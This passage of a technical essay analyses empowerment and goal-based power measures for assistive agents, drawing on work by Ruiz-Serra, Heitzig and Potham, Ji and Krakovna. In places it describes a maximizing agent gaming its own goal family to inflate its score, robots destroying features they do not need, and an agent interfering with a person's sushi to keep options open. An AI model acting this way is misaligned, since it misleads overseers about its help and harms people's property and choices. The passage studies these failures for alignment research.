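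A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore turn on the toggles and lock the doors. The difference is 5.3 bits here and grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the toggles would give 300 bits and the doors only 8.6.

Counting whole trajectories gives credit for flipping the same toggles in a different order, which might explain the result. The next table shows the same calculation for two narrower outcomes.

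| What works | Empowerment over the trajectory | Empowerment over the final state | Empowerment over the final room | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 toggles | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0 of 4 |
| 4 doors | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 4 of 4 |

Three steps can produce 64 different board settings, so the toggles still give more empowerment when only the final state counts. The ranking reverses when the outcome is the room where the person ends up, with the hub as a fifth possibility. This second measure is goal-space empowerment, with a goal map that keeps the person's location and drops the toggles.

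As in the toggle example, people's goals in rich environments are few and coarse compared with the number of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of someone who cares whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. The room holds many particles, and full-state empowerment gives as much credit for moving each one as for cleaning the room.

### The same information with every goal missed

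Narrowing the outcome to the goal features does not fix the other failure, in which behaviour reveals the goal but misses it. The robot that always puts its block one place too far to the right still fails this way. Suppose there are two goals and a person reaches the intended one 90% of the time. The other attempts end in a breakdown that looks the same for both goals. An observer can identify the goal in nine attempts out of ten and learns nothing about it from the tenth, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

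Now someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing each goal has the results that pursuing the other used to have. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90% to 0, and the floor from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of equally likely goals and any rearrangement that leaves no goal in its original place. Their proof assumes that pursuing one goal never achieved another before the change. So no formula could calculate a guaranteed success rate from goal revelation alone.

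Swapping labels does no harm when an agent invents its own skills, because skill 3 is just whatever the agent does when it receives the code 3. But when the labels are a person's goals, each one must be matched to behavior that achieves it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who observed in 2022 that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface leaves the mutual information between the user's commands and the next state unchanged. Maximizing this information alone would therefore not favor a working keyboard over a scrambled one.

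### How trajectories fail to reveal goals

A trajectory can leave an observer uncertain about the goal because several goals lead to the same behaviour, or because different behaviours lead to the same trajectory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call these aliasing and ambiguity. They group together all goals that make the person act identically in every situation that could arise, and write Z for the group that the goal belongs to. The uncertainty about the goal G after seeing the trajectory ξ then splits exactly:

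H(G|ξ) = H(G|Z) + H(Z|ξ).

H(G|Z) is the aliasing and H(Z|ξ) is the ambiguity. Goal revelation equals the information the trajectory gives about Z, so it cannot exceed the entropy of Z.

Suppose a designer writes a hundred instructions for a robot, of which fifty lead it to switch a lamp on and fifty to switch it off. A uniform prior over the hundred goals has an entropy of 6.64 bits. But the robot has only two behaviours, so even a perfect view of what it does reveals only which one it chose. Goal revelation is therefore at most 1 bit, and aliasing accounts for the other 5.64. A long list of goals need not reward much control, because the control rewarded depends on how many different behaviours the goals call for.

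To compare the measures in less contrived situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose one of 8 actions, each of which could lead to any of 5 outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, ambiguity accounted for 1.69 bits and aliasing for only 0.14, so random outcomes contributed far more to the uncertainty than shared behaviour did.

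The same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor agreed on the best state in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare such figures to a coin flip. Disagreements were also usually small. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. However, the simulation left out both causes of the dramatic failures. Every outcome was a possible goal, unlike on the toggle board, and the connections between goals and outcomes were never scrambled. Even so, agreement between the rankings fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes increased.

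### Adapting to a reward that arrives later

Empowerment might still prepare an agent well for tasks that nobody has specified yet. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani proposed this hypothesis in 2014. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved a version of it and found where it fails.

They consider an agent that has learned a set of skills from some starting state. Someone then draws a reward function at random and shows it to the agent, which picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The rewards of different states are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero, and in the simplest case every state has the same variance. This treats all states alike. A fixed skill would earn zero on average, so any positive average comes from being able to choose. Ji and colleagues call this average adaptation and prove that

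adaptation ≥ I(Z;S₊ | S₀ = s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where the information is the effective empowerment of the skills, in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). The guarantee comes to about a third of a unit of reward per bit. The proof rests on the fact that skills cannot carry much information unless they lead to different distributions of states. If the distributions differ, then randomly drawn rewards will usually favour some skills over others.

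For example, suppose each of K skills always leads to its own target state, and the variance of the rewards equals the number of targets, as the theorem requires. With 2 skills, adaptation is 0.80 and the bound guarantees 0.34. With 16 skills, adaptation is 7.1 and the bound guarantees only 1.4. In numerical tests, Ji and colleagues also found that the bound was tightest when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes.

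A lower bound does not ensure that the state with more empowerment allows better adaptation. Ji and colleagues compare two agents. One can reach either of two targets with certainty. The other can aim at any of three targets but hits the intended one only 77% of the time, with its misses split evenly between the other two. The reliable agent has more empowerment, 1 bit compared with 0.57, but the unreliable agent has higher adaptation, 0.95 compared with 0.80. At 77% accuracy, this reversal depends on giving rewards a larger variance when there are more targets. With a variance of 1 in both cases, adaptation would be 0.56 for the reliable agent and 0.55 for the unreliable one. But if the unreliable agent hit its target 80% of the time, it would adapt better under either choice of variance and still have only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

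The guarantee weakens when rewards depend more on some features than on others. Ji and colleagues show that it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the rewards' smallest variance in any direction, where a direction is a pattern of differences between states. If rewards never vary along some direction, the guarantee is zero. They also construct cases in which skills carry arbitrarily large amounts of information and adaptation is exactly zero. For example, suppose the robot from earlier has learned eight skills, each of which moves its gripper to a different position without touching the block. It has 3 bits of control, but if rewards depend only on the block, no skill is better than any other.

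Rewards based on a goal map are concentrated in this way whenever φ drops a feature, and full-state empowerment then gives no guarantee about adaptation. We still get a guarantee if we measure empowerment over the goal features instead. The proof uses only the distribution of outcomes under each skill, so it also works with φ(S₊) in place of S₊, for rewards that treat all goal values alike.

Continuous spaces add another difficulty, because an agent can distinguish outcomes that hardly differ. Suppose a robot has 1,024 skills, each of which places a block at a different exact position, and all the positions are within 1 mm of the same point. With γ close to 1, these skills carry almost 10 bits of information. If the reward is smooth, changing by at most one unit per metre the block moves, the average rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.002. Ji and colleagues prove that this can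 happen with any number of skills in a region of any size, so even unlimited empowerment need not improve adaptation to smooth rewards.

The negative distance to a goal is a smooth reward of this kind. A success-or-failure reward is not smooth, but with a tolerance of 5 cm, all 1,024 placements would earn the same reward for almost every goal. With this tolerance, the reward therefore does not depend on most of the control that makes empowerment misleading here.

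### Choosing the family of goals

Restricting the outcome to what the goals distinguish solves the problems of the toggles and the tiny movements, but the answer then depends on which goals are in the family. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, a condition they call coverage. The current state then always achieves some goal, so the sum in the formula is at least 1 and individual power is never negative.

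Coverage is easy to satisfy. The four goals that specify only the block's place, and not the lamp, gripper or coin, cover all 128 states of the robot's table. Even a single goal that every state achieves would meet the condition. Coverage therefore ensures that every state achieves some goal, but not that the goals distinguish between states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the condition and assume instead that no goal is achieved at the start, because an observer could otherwise identify the goal before anyone had acted. In their version, individual power is minus infinity when no goal is attainable, as with the toggle board.

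The measure also depends on how finely the family divides different parts of the world, because the formula counts every goal equally. For example, an assistant might be able to help a person control either a block with 4 possible places or a lamp with a dimmer. If the family describes the lamp only as on or off, the block offers 2 bits and the lamp 1 bit, so the assistant helps with the block. If the family lists 100 levels of brightness, the lamp offers 6.6 bits and the assistant helps with the lamp, even though the person and the room are the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such differences in detail or breadth could distort the measure.

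Adding a feature that nobody controls can also lower individual power, but it doesn't change empowerment. If the goals are the robot's 64 combinations of block, lamp and gripper, and it has enough time to reach any of them, its individual power is 6 bits. If the goals also specify how a coin will land at the very end, there are 128 of them, each with a 50% chance of success. With ζ = 2, individual power falls to log₂(128 × 0.5²), or 5 bits, while empowerment stays at 6.

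These distortions become more serious if the system that maximizes the measure can influence the goal family. It could then raise its score by changing the list of goals, without making people better able to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals, the training of the world model and its level of detail could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate results, and so lead to wishful thinking. A forerunner of their paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gave the same warning about training the world model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximizing individual power can game the choice of its goal family, but leave the analysis and a proposed repair to a companion manuscript. An agent does not have this opportunity if designers fix the goal space before training, though the space can still contain the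 designers' own distortions.

Heitzig and Potham suggest removing the choice by making every possible state a goal, or every possible continuation of the current trajectory if the same state can be reached in several ways. But then every sequence of toggle flips becomes a goal the person can attain, which brings back the original problem. If we apply their formula to the earlier example with negligible discounting, the toggles give about 9.2 bits of individual power and the doors 4 bits, so the assistant would lock the doors again.

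They also mention weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights by observing what the person does. Toggle patterns that nobody wants would then get very little weight. But this puts a goal prior back into the measure, and the assistant would need evidence about people's real goals. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure so that it wouldn't need such evidence.

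## Control over things the goals do not mention

A robot that earns reward only for placing a block can still learn to protect its gripper, because it needs the gripper to move the block. Training that directly rewards only control over the goal features can therefore produce agents that also control other things. Which other things they control depends on the environment as much as on φ.

### Four kinds of feature

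Let V(s,g) be the highest expected return of any policy from state s when the goal is g. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it achieves the goal, and the attempt then ends. If the fastest certain route to the goal takes n steps, V(s,g) = γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, V(s,g) is the best possible success rate.

To sort the features of a state, we can change one of them, keep the rest the same and see whether V changes.

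| Kind of feature | Test | Example | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | φ keeps it | The block's place | Rewards giving it whatever value the goal specifies |
| Instrumental | φ drops it, but V(s,g) depends on it for at least one goal | Whether the gripper works | Rewards keeping it in a helpful condition |
| Unused | φ drops it, the agent can change it, and V(s,g) never depends on it | The lamp | Neither rewards nor penalizes any change |
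| Uncontrollable | No action affects it | The coin | Rewards reacting to it, at most |

An uncontrollable feature can still affect whether the robot reaches its goals. For instance, daylight might determine whether the robot's camera can find the block. Training can then teach the robot to move differently in the dark, but not to control the daylight.

Designers choose the goal features when they write φ. The other kinds of feature depend on the environment and the robot's body, so we can't tell from φ alone which features are instrumental. If the camera needed the lamp's light to find the block, the lamp would be instrumental under the same φ.

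### Average attainability and the broken gripper

The average attainability of goals from a state s is

A(s) = E[V(s,g)] = Σ p(g) V(s,g),

where the average runs over goals from the prior. It is the return that a perfectly trained robot could expect from s before learning its goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues' measure POWER is similar, but averages over reward functions instead of goals.

Every goal here is a value of φ, yet A(s) depends on the full state. Two states with the same φ(s) can lead to different places, because the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) depend on everything in s. To see this on the robot's table, add one more feature to the state: whether the gripper works. Take two states that both have the block in the first place and differ only in the gripper. With a working gripper, the robot can achieve all four block goals, so without discounting

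A(s) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

With a broken gripper, it can achieve only the goal that the block already satisfies, so

A(s) = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4.

Goal-space empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, although φ(s) is the same in both states.

Suppose the robot can grab at the block roughly, which breaks the gripper before it closes, or approach it gently. The rough approach succeeds in a quarter of episodes and the gentle one in all of them, so training favours the gentle approach even though the reward has no term for the gripper. The robot learns to be gentle only if grippers can break during training. In a simulator where they never break, both approaches earn the same return.

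### Why the robot knocks over the lamp

Now suppose the lamp stands between the block and its target. Carrying the block around the lamp takes six steps, while carrying it straight ahead takes five but knocks the lamp over. With γ = 0.95, the return is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 for the longer route and 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 for the shorter one, so the best policy knocks over the lamp.

The lamp counts as unused because V(s,g) is 0.774 whether the lamp is standing or on its side. The arm loses no time by pushing through it.

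The robot has a reason to touch the lamp only because doing so saves time. Without discounting, both routes earn a return of 1, and which one the robot learns depends on chance during training. A reward of −1 for every step before success restores the preference for the shorter route.

A feature can therefore carry information about the robot's goal even if nobody rewarded the robot for controlling it. If the lamp blocks the way to two of the four places, the robot knocks it over when its goal is one of those two and leaves it standing otherwise. An observer who saw only the lamp would learn 1 bit about the goal. This control is a by-product, and it would disappear if someone moved the lamp a few centimetres out of the way. The robot would still protect its gripper, which it needs wherever the lamp is.

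### One known goal or many possible goals

Average attainability describes the robot's prospects before it knows its goal. Once an episode begins and the robot has its goal, only V(s,g) for that goal matters. The robot then has a reason to protect the gripper if the goal requires moving the block, and only until the block is in place.

For example, suppose the robot can finish in five steps by dropping the block in a way that breaks the gripper, or in six by setting the block down gently. If the episode ends there and the next one starts with a new gripper, the robot does better by breaking the gripper (0.774 against 0.735, as in the lamp example).

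The calculation changes if another goal may follow. Suppose that, once the robot has achieved the first goal, there is a probability q that someone draws a second goal from the prior, with its own reward of 1. If every further move of the block takes six steps, the average attainability with a working gripper is (1 + 3 × 0.735)/4 ≈ 0.801. With a broken one it is 0.25. Discounted to the start of the episode, the expected returns are

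gentle: 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.801 × q ≈ 0.735 + 0.589q,

rough: 0.774 + 0.774 × 0.25 × q ≈ 0.774 + 0.193q.

The gentle release is better whenever q, the chance of another goal, is above about 0.1, so above that value the robot preserves the gripper for goals it does not yet have. No value of q would make it spare the lamp, because a fallen lamp does not make any block goal harder to reach.

An agent that maximizes potential empowerment has no goal, so it acquires control that might never be useful. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues tested such an agent on a five-by-five grid with walls. The agent starts at the bottom of a corridor and can pick up or put down a key at the top. It can enter some cells only if it has the key. At each step, the agent's reward is the potential empowerment of its current state. After training, it walks to the key, picks it up and goes to the centre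 of the grid. On an open grid without a key, the agent goes directly to the centre.

The outcome in this experiment is the full state, which includes the key, so some of the empowerment could come from control over the key itself. But the key would still be useful if the outcome were only the agent's position, because an agent with the key can follow every route open to an agent without it, and also routes through the locked cells. The key is therefore an instrumental feature for goals that specify only a position. A goal-conditioned agent that knew its target would fetch the key only if the target lay behind a lock or the key opened a shorter route.

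In Crafter, Ji and colleagues' empowerment-maximizing agent similarly gathers materials and makes tools.

### Keeping options open while pursuing a goal

Between an agent with one settled goal and an agent with none is an agent that pursues a goal but prepares for a change. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, modified the definition of empowerment to describe this case. Goal-directed empowerment takes the usual maximum, but only over distributions of action sequences whose expected return on the current task is at least some threshold:

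max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ) over p(aⁿ), subject to E[Q(s,Aⁿ)] ≥ Q̄.

Here Sₙ is the state after n actions, Q(s,aⁿ) is the expected return from taking the actions aⁿ and then acting optimally, and Q̄ is the threshold. In practice, a parameter μ determines how much return matters relative to empowerment. With μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and with a very large μ the agent follows the optimal policy for its task.

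Pursuing a goal reduces empowerment. In a small maze, the agent averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment when it ignored the goal. As μ increased, this fell towards zero because fewer action sequences were good enough for the task.

A low μ can keep the agent from finishing the task. In one of Catenacci Volpi and Polani's grids, the shortest route to the goal runs through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options. With μ = 0.03, the agent stops at the tunnel's entrance, with 0.04 it stops one cell inside, and with 0.17 it goes through and reaches the goal.

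They then tested whether keeping options open helps when the goal changes. On a larger grid, one agent took the shortest route, through a tunnel, while another took a longer, more open route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal jumped to a random cell, and both agents set off for the new goal. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did at least as well after the change as the other agent, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open because the goal moved in every trial. If the goal had sometimes stayed in place, the agent on the open route would have needed more steps to reach it, which this comparison leaves out.

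In another experiment, the agent could choose between two goals. It travelled along a corridor of cells from which it could still head for either goal, and chose one as late as the required return allowed.

The benefit of preparing for later goals is clearer in environments that do not reset between tasks. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) warns that a robot there may create problems for tasks it has not yet received. Its method chooses the plan that minimizes the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of the next one. The second term is average attainability expressed as a cost.

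*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) measured the benefit of planning ahead in a simulated restaurant. A robot cook working alone averaged 510 seconds per task when it planned only for the current task, and 456 seconds when it also considered the next one. For a robot that only cleaned, planning ahead saved 1 second out of 100. How a robot left the room evidently mattered much more for some sets of tasks than for others. These robots had an explicit term for future costs, so the results show how much foresight helps but not whether ordinary goal-conditioned training would produce it.

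### When omitted features suffer

People may care about features that a robot doesn't need, such as the lamp. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions, optimizing some features of the world pushes all the others as low as they can go. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each.
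- The robot's objective increases with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest.
- All the attributes share a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of a common allowance.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.

If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the shared constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute in its objective. The state would therefore not be the best one for the robot.

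Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the system keeps shifting them until revenue and quality are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero, where utility is only 14.1. In this example, optimization helps people at first but later harms them.

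The first theorem allows for a final state that is no worse than the starting one, but a second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If so, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any chosen level.

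### Features that share no resource

The argument depends on the shared constraint, C. If C does not depend on an omitted attribute, lowering that attribute frees nothing for the robot to use, so the proof gives no reason for the attribute to fall. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and found the model too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem.

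The robot's room illustrates both cases. Sparing the lamp takes an extra step, so the lamp and the block compete for the robot's time. A picture on the far wall takes up none of the robot's time, space or energy. The discount that favours knocking over the lamp also favours leaving the picture alone, because going over to it would delay the reward.

This is less reassuring if few features are really unrelated to the goals. Commenting on the theorem in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes the danger as an AI system that takes the resources supporting an omitted attribute and uses them elsewhere. A robot arm with one minute to move a block has little use for most of what is in the room. A system with more time and more ways to act could use more of it, which would make previously unused features instrumental.

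Reaching a goal also differs from the open-ended optimization in the theorem because a goal-conditioned robot has nothing more to gain once φ(s) = g, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot always gains from more of the attributes in its objective. The post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* discusses an AI that builds widgets. If the AI aims for as many as possible, or for a very high number such as 10,000, it benefits from more control over the world. If it aims for 15, it would seem to have less reason to seek control, but it can still gain by making its results less variable, which can require control over whatever might disturb them.

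A modest target therefore removes the incentive for further control only if the agent can already reach it reliably and quickly. Suppose the lamp's cable catches on the robot's arm and spoils one attempt in twenty. Cutting the cable first would raise the robot's success rate from 95% to 100%. The goal is still modest, but the cable is now an instrumental feature, and the robot has a reason to destroy it.

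### Protecting features without listing them

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to require the robot to hold constant every attribute that its objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain for people. But the robot must then control each of these attributes. A second NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the objective. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

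Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, took a different approach and added average attainability to the reward. Their agent has a current task and also earns reward for remaining able to complete a possible later task in the same environment. The later task is to reach a state drawn uniformly from all possible states. The added reward is proportional to

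Σ F(i) V_i(s), with V_i(s) = E[γ^N],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and N is the number of steps that the best policy for that task would need. This is A(s) for goals that specify the full state.

The experiments used small grids. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the target. An agent with no added reward broke the vase in every episode, while the agent with the future-task reward walked around it. Estimating the reward with a neural network makes larger environments feasible, but that version still caused 0.12 side effects per episode.

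This protection depends on the breadth of the future goals. If all future goals concerned the robot's block, A(s) would be the same whether the lamp was standing or broken, and the robot would still knock it over. If goals instead specify the full state, and the robot can never set the lamp upright again, every goal with a standing lamp becomes unattainable. If these are half of all the goals, undiscounted average attainability falls by half.

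Krakovna and colleagues also tested the narrowest set of future goals, which contained only a return to the starting state. This protected the vase but failed in a second grid, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. The agent could not restore the starting state whichever way it pushed, so it took the quickest route and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could move it again. An agent with all states as possible future goals pushed the box sideways instead.

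The added reward is also limited because it measures only the agent's own ability to complete future tasks, as *Be Considerate* (2021) makes explicit. If a robot put a vase on a shelf that only it can reach, its average attainability would not fall, even though the vase's owner could no longer use the vase.

Talukder and colleagues tested how much ignoring others slows down the cook, cleaner and server robots in their restaurant. Tasks took an average of 377 seconds when each robot planned only for its current task, 321 when it also considered its own next task, and 299 when it considered everyone's. When the cleaner considered everyone's next task and was told to clear a table, it washed the dirty bowl and left it at the sink, where the others could use it. Under the other two kinds of planning, it left the bowl dirty on a shared surface.

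Rewarding average attainability can also make an agent interfere with people. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, after which the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi. The agent with the future-task reward therefore took the dish off the belt, although its task had nothing to do with sushi. An agent with no added reward left the dish on the belt.

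Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the agent with one that does nothing. The agent gets the full added reward if it can complete future tasks at least as well as it could have after doing nothing. If the agent did nothing, the person would eat the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. It still loses reward if it breaks the vase. They proved that, in deterministic environments, this comparison removes the incentive to interfere.

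They argue that penalizing a loss of empowerment would not work as well, because empowerment depends on how much the agent can control, not on which outcomes it can reach. An agent that saved the sushi and broke the vase might end up with as much empowerment as if it had done nothing.

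## Goals over hand-chosen features and what agents learn to control

Designers who choose goal features by hand usually pick the position of whatever they want the agent to move. To reach such goals, the agent has to control much more than that position. Experiments with simulated robots and a survival game show what else the agent learns to control and how its behaviour changes with the choice of features.

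### One goal map for three tasks

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same goal map φ for all three of their robot arm tasks. It keeps an object's position and drops everything about the arm, but the arm had to move differently in each task. In one, the designers locked the arm's fingers, and it learned to push and roll a box across a table. In another, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck just hard enough for the puck to slide there and stop. In the third, the target was in the air, so the arm had to grasp the box and lift it. Since the goal features were the same throughout, the environment determined which features of the arm were instrumental.

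The 2018 set of tasks from Plappert and colleagues includes one with no object, in which φ keeps the gripper's position. That position is then the goal feature, so the gripper is no longer just a means of moving something else.

In the simplest block task with the robotic hand, φ is the block's rotation about one axis. Harder block tasks specify rotation about all three axes, and the hardest also specifies the block's position to within 1 cm. Even in the one-axis task, the hand has to keep hold of the block, because it cannot turn a block it has dropped.

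The form of the reward can also affect how well an agent learns to control instrumental features. Plappert and colleagues found that training with hindsight relabelling usually worked better with a success-or-failure reward than with a graded distance reward. They suggest that a success-or-failure reward is easier for a neural network to predict, and that a graded reward pushes the hand to start turning the object at once, when it might do better to get a proper grip first. They did not test these explanations separately.

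### Giving the decoder only some features

Designers of methods that learn skills without goals can similarly choose which features the decoder receives. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced DIAYN in *Diversity is All You Need*. They first gave the decoder all 111 numbers that a simulated four-legged "ant" observes. The ant learned to jump, flip onto its back, turn on the spot and walk in various curves, but not to walk in a straight line.

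In one variant, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the decoder only the ant's centre of mass. A skill then earned reward only if it moved the ant somewhere distinctive, so turning on the spot earned none. They tested the variant on a task with five waypoints, where a separate controller picked a new skill every 100 steps and earned a point for each waypoint the ant reached in the right order. The score was higher with the restricted decoder than with the full one. They used the restriction in no other experiment, so this result is their only evidence for it.

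*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) examined the paths an ant follows under each learned skill. DIAYN needed a decoder restricted to the ant's x and y coordinates to learn competitive navigation skills. The paper's own method, which favours skills with predictable effects, produced fairly consistent paths without this restriction. Limiting it to x and y made each skill's path vary even less between attempts.

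### Seeking options and using them

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues combined restricted features with an explicit reward for empowerment. Their method uses a skill policy, which carries out skills, and an option-seeking policy, which looks for states where those skills give the agent more control. It estimates that control by averaging over eight randomly drawn skills. In the robot experiments, the option-seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode and a random skill then runs for 300, so the agent practises its skills in the places the option-seeking policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes instead, the agent still learned skills from its usual starting point, but the option-seeking policy no longer reliably found good states.

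The restriction to chosen features, which play the role of φ(s), applies only to the decoder. It gives each skill a score:

score = z · [e(φ(s₊)) − e(φ(s₀))] / τ.

Here s₀ is the state where the skill began, s₊ is a later state, and τ is fixed at 0.1. The neural network e turns the chosen features into a short list of numbers. The code z is a direction in the space of those lists, so a skill scores well if it moves e's output far in the direction z.

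For example, suppose the only feature is a ball's position, which e returns in metres. Each skill is then a compass direction. If the "east" skill sends the ball 1 m east, its score is 1/0.1 = 10. To turn the score into an estimate of information, the method subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over all directions, which is about 7.9. The result is 2.1 nats, or about 3 bits. If the ball moves only 1 cm, the estimate is 0.14 bits.

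The subtraction also reduces the incentive to explore. If the ball rolls 2 m instead of 1 m, the score doubles, but the estimate rises only from 3.0 to 3.5 bits. Ji and colleagues therefore left the subtraction out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in, so that the reward encouraged exploration early and estimated empowerment by the end.

### The same ant with two sets of features

Ji and colleagues tested the method in four settings.

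| Setting | What the decoder receives | Where the option-seeking policy takes the agent | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and ball | All 42 features | To the middle of the arena | Take the ant in different directions |
| Ant and ball | The ball's x and y | To the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| Gripper and three cubes | The cubes' nine coordinates | To a spot behind the cubes | Knock the cubes in different directions |
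| Crafter | The 12 inventory entries | To materials, which it gathers | Make tools, mine and build |

The two ant experiments use the same body and arena but define goals over different features. When goals include all 42 features, among them the joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball, the option-seeking policy walks to the middle of the arena and stays there. The middle is a good starting point because it is far from every wall. When goals include only the ball's position, the ant can score only by moving the ball, so its legs become instrumental features that the skills use to kick the ball.

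The two experiments also differed in where the ant and the ball started. In the 42-feature version, the ant starts near a corner, with the ball 1.5 m past the centre. In the ball version, the ball starts at the centre and the ant starts 80% of the way there. Walking to the middle therefore takes the ant to the ball, and the shorter distance also makes contact more likely. The skills are better evidence that the features mattered, because they spread the ant around the arena in the 42-feature version and the ball in the ball version.

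It is also unclear how much the ant ignored the ball in the 42-feature version. Ji and colleagues say only that the ant can be empowered without interacting with the ball, and they measured how far the ant moved but not how far the ball did. Kicking the ball would have counted, since its position was among the 42 features. But z had only two dimensions in both versions, and the ant could probably cover both dimensions by walking around, which is easier than steering a ball.

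*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) compared decoders for training a four-legged robot. One received the body's linear and angular velocity. Another also received the direction of gravity, which shows how the body is tilted, and the robot trained with it learned skills that varied more in tilt.

Choosing features does not guarantee that an agent learns to control them. Ji and colleagues trained agents with two older empowerment methods on the same features. In the 42-feature version, the agents barely moved. In the ball version, they did not consistently go near the ball, and agents trained with one of the methods sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the ant has fewer ways to move it.

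### Cubes and an inventory

In the cube experiment, the gripper starts at the edge of the play area, far from three cubes in a corner. The decoder receives no information about the gripper, so moving it brings no reward unless a cube also moves. The option-seeking policy nevertheless learned to bring the gripper behind the cubes and hold it there, ready for whichever skill came next. The gripper can presumably knock the cubes into the open from behind, while from the front it would push them against the walls. The older methods disturbed the cubes but did not stay close to them.

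Crafter has many more instrumental features. The agent observes 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition, but the decoder receives only the inventory. If the decoder had also received health, an agent that could finish at any of eight health levels would have gained 3 bits, even though seven of the eight skills would leave it below full health.

After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, without any reward from the game. The best earlier method that explored without game rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In one run, the option-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, the agent used different skills to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling or defeat an enemy.

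Many of these actions concern features outside the inventory. A crafting table stands in the world, but it is instrumental because the agent needs one to make tools. The agent also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, although the decoder received neither the agent's health nor the enemies' positions. A dead agent can no longer change its inventory, so staying alive is instrumental as well. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived also learned to protect itself, but it did not learn the more complex crafting.

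Early in training, the agent built shelters out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appeared. Ji and colleagues interpret this as changing the environment to preserve future control. A simpler possibility is that the shelters are partly a by-product of skills that use up materials. Placing a plant uses up a sapling and placing a table uses up wood, so both actions change the inventory directly. Ji and colleagues show selected examples from all five training runs but do not report how often the agent built a shelter or how much longer it survived inside one.

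The achievement count is also an imperfect measure of empowerment. When Ji and colleagues never subtracted the correction term from the score, the agent reached more than 9 achievements, but its reward no longer estimated empowerment. When they subtracted it from the start, the agent reached far fewer. Some of the agent's success in the game therefore came from the extra incentive to explore.

### High information from tiny movements

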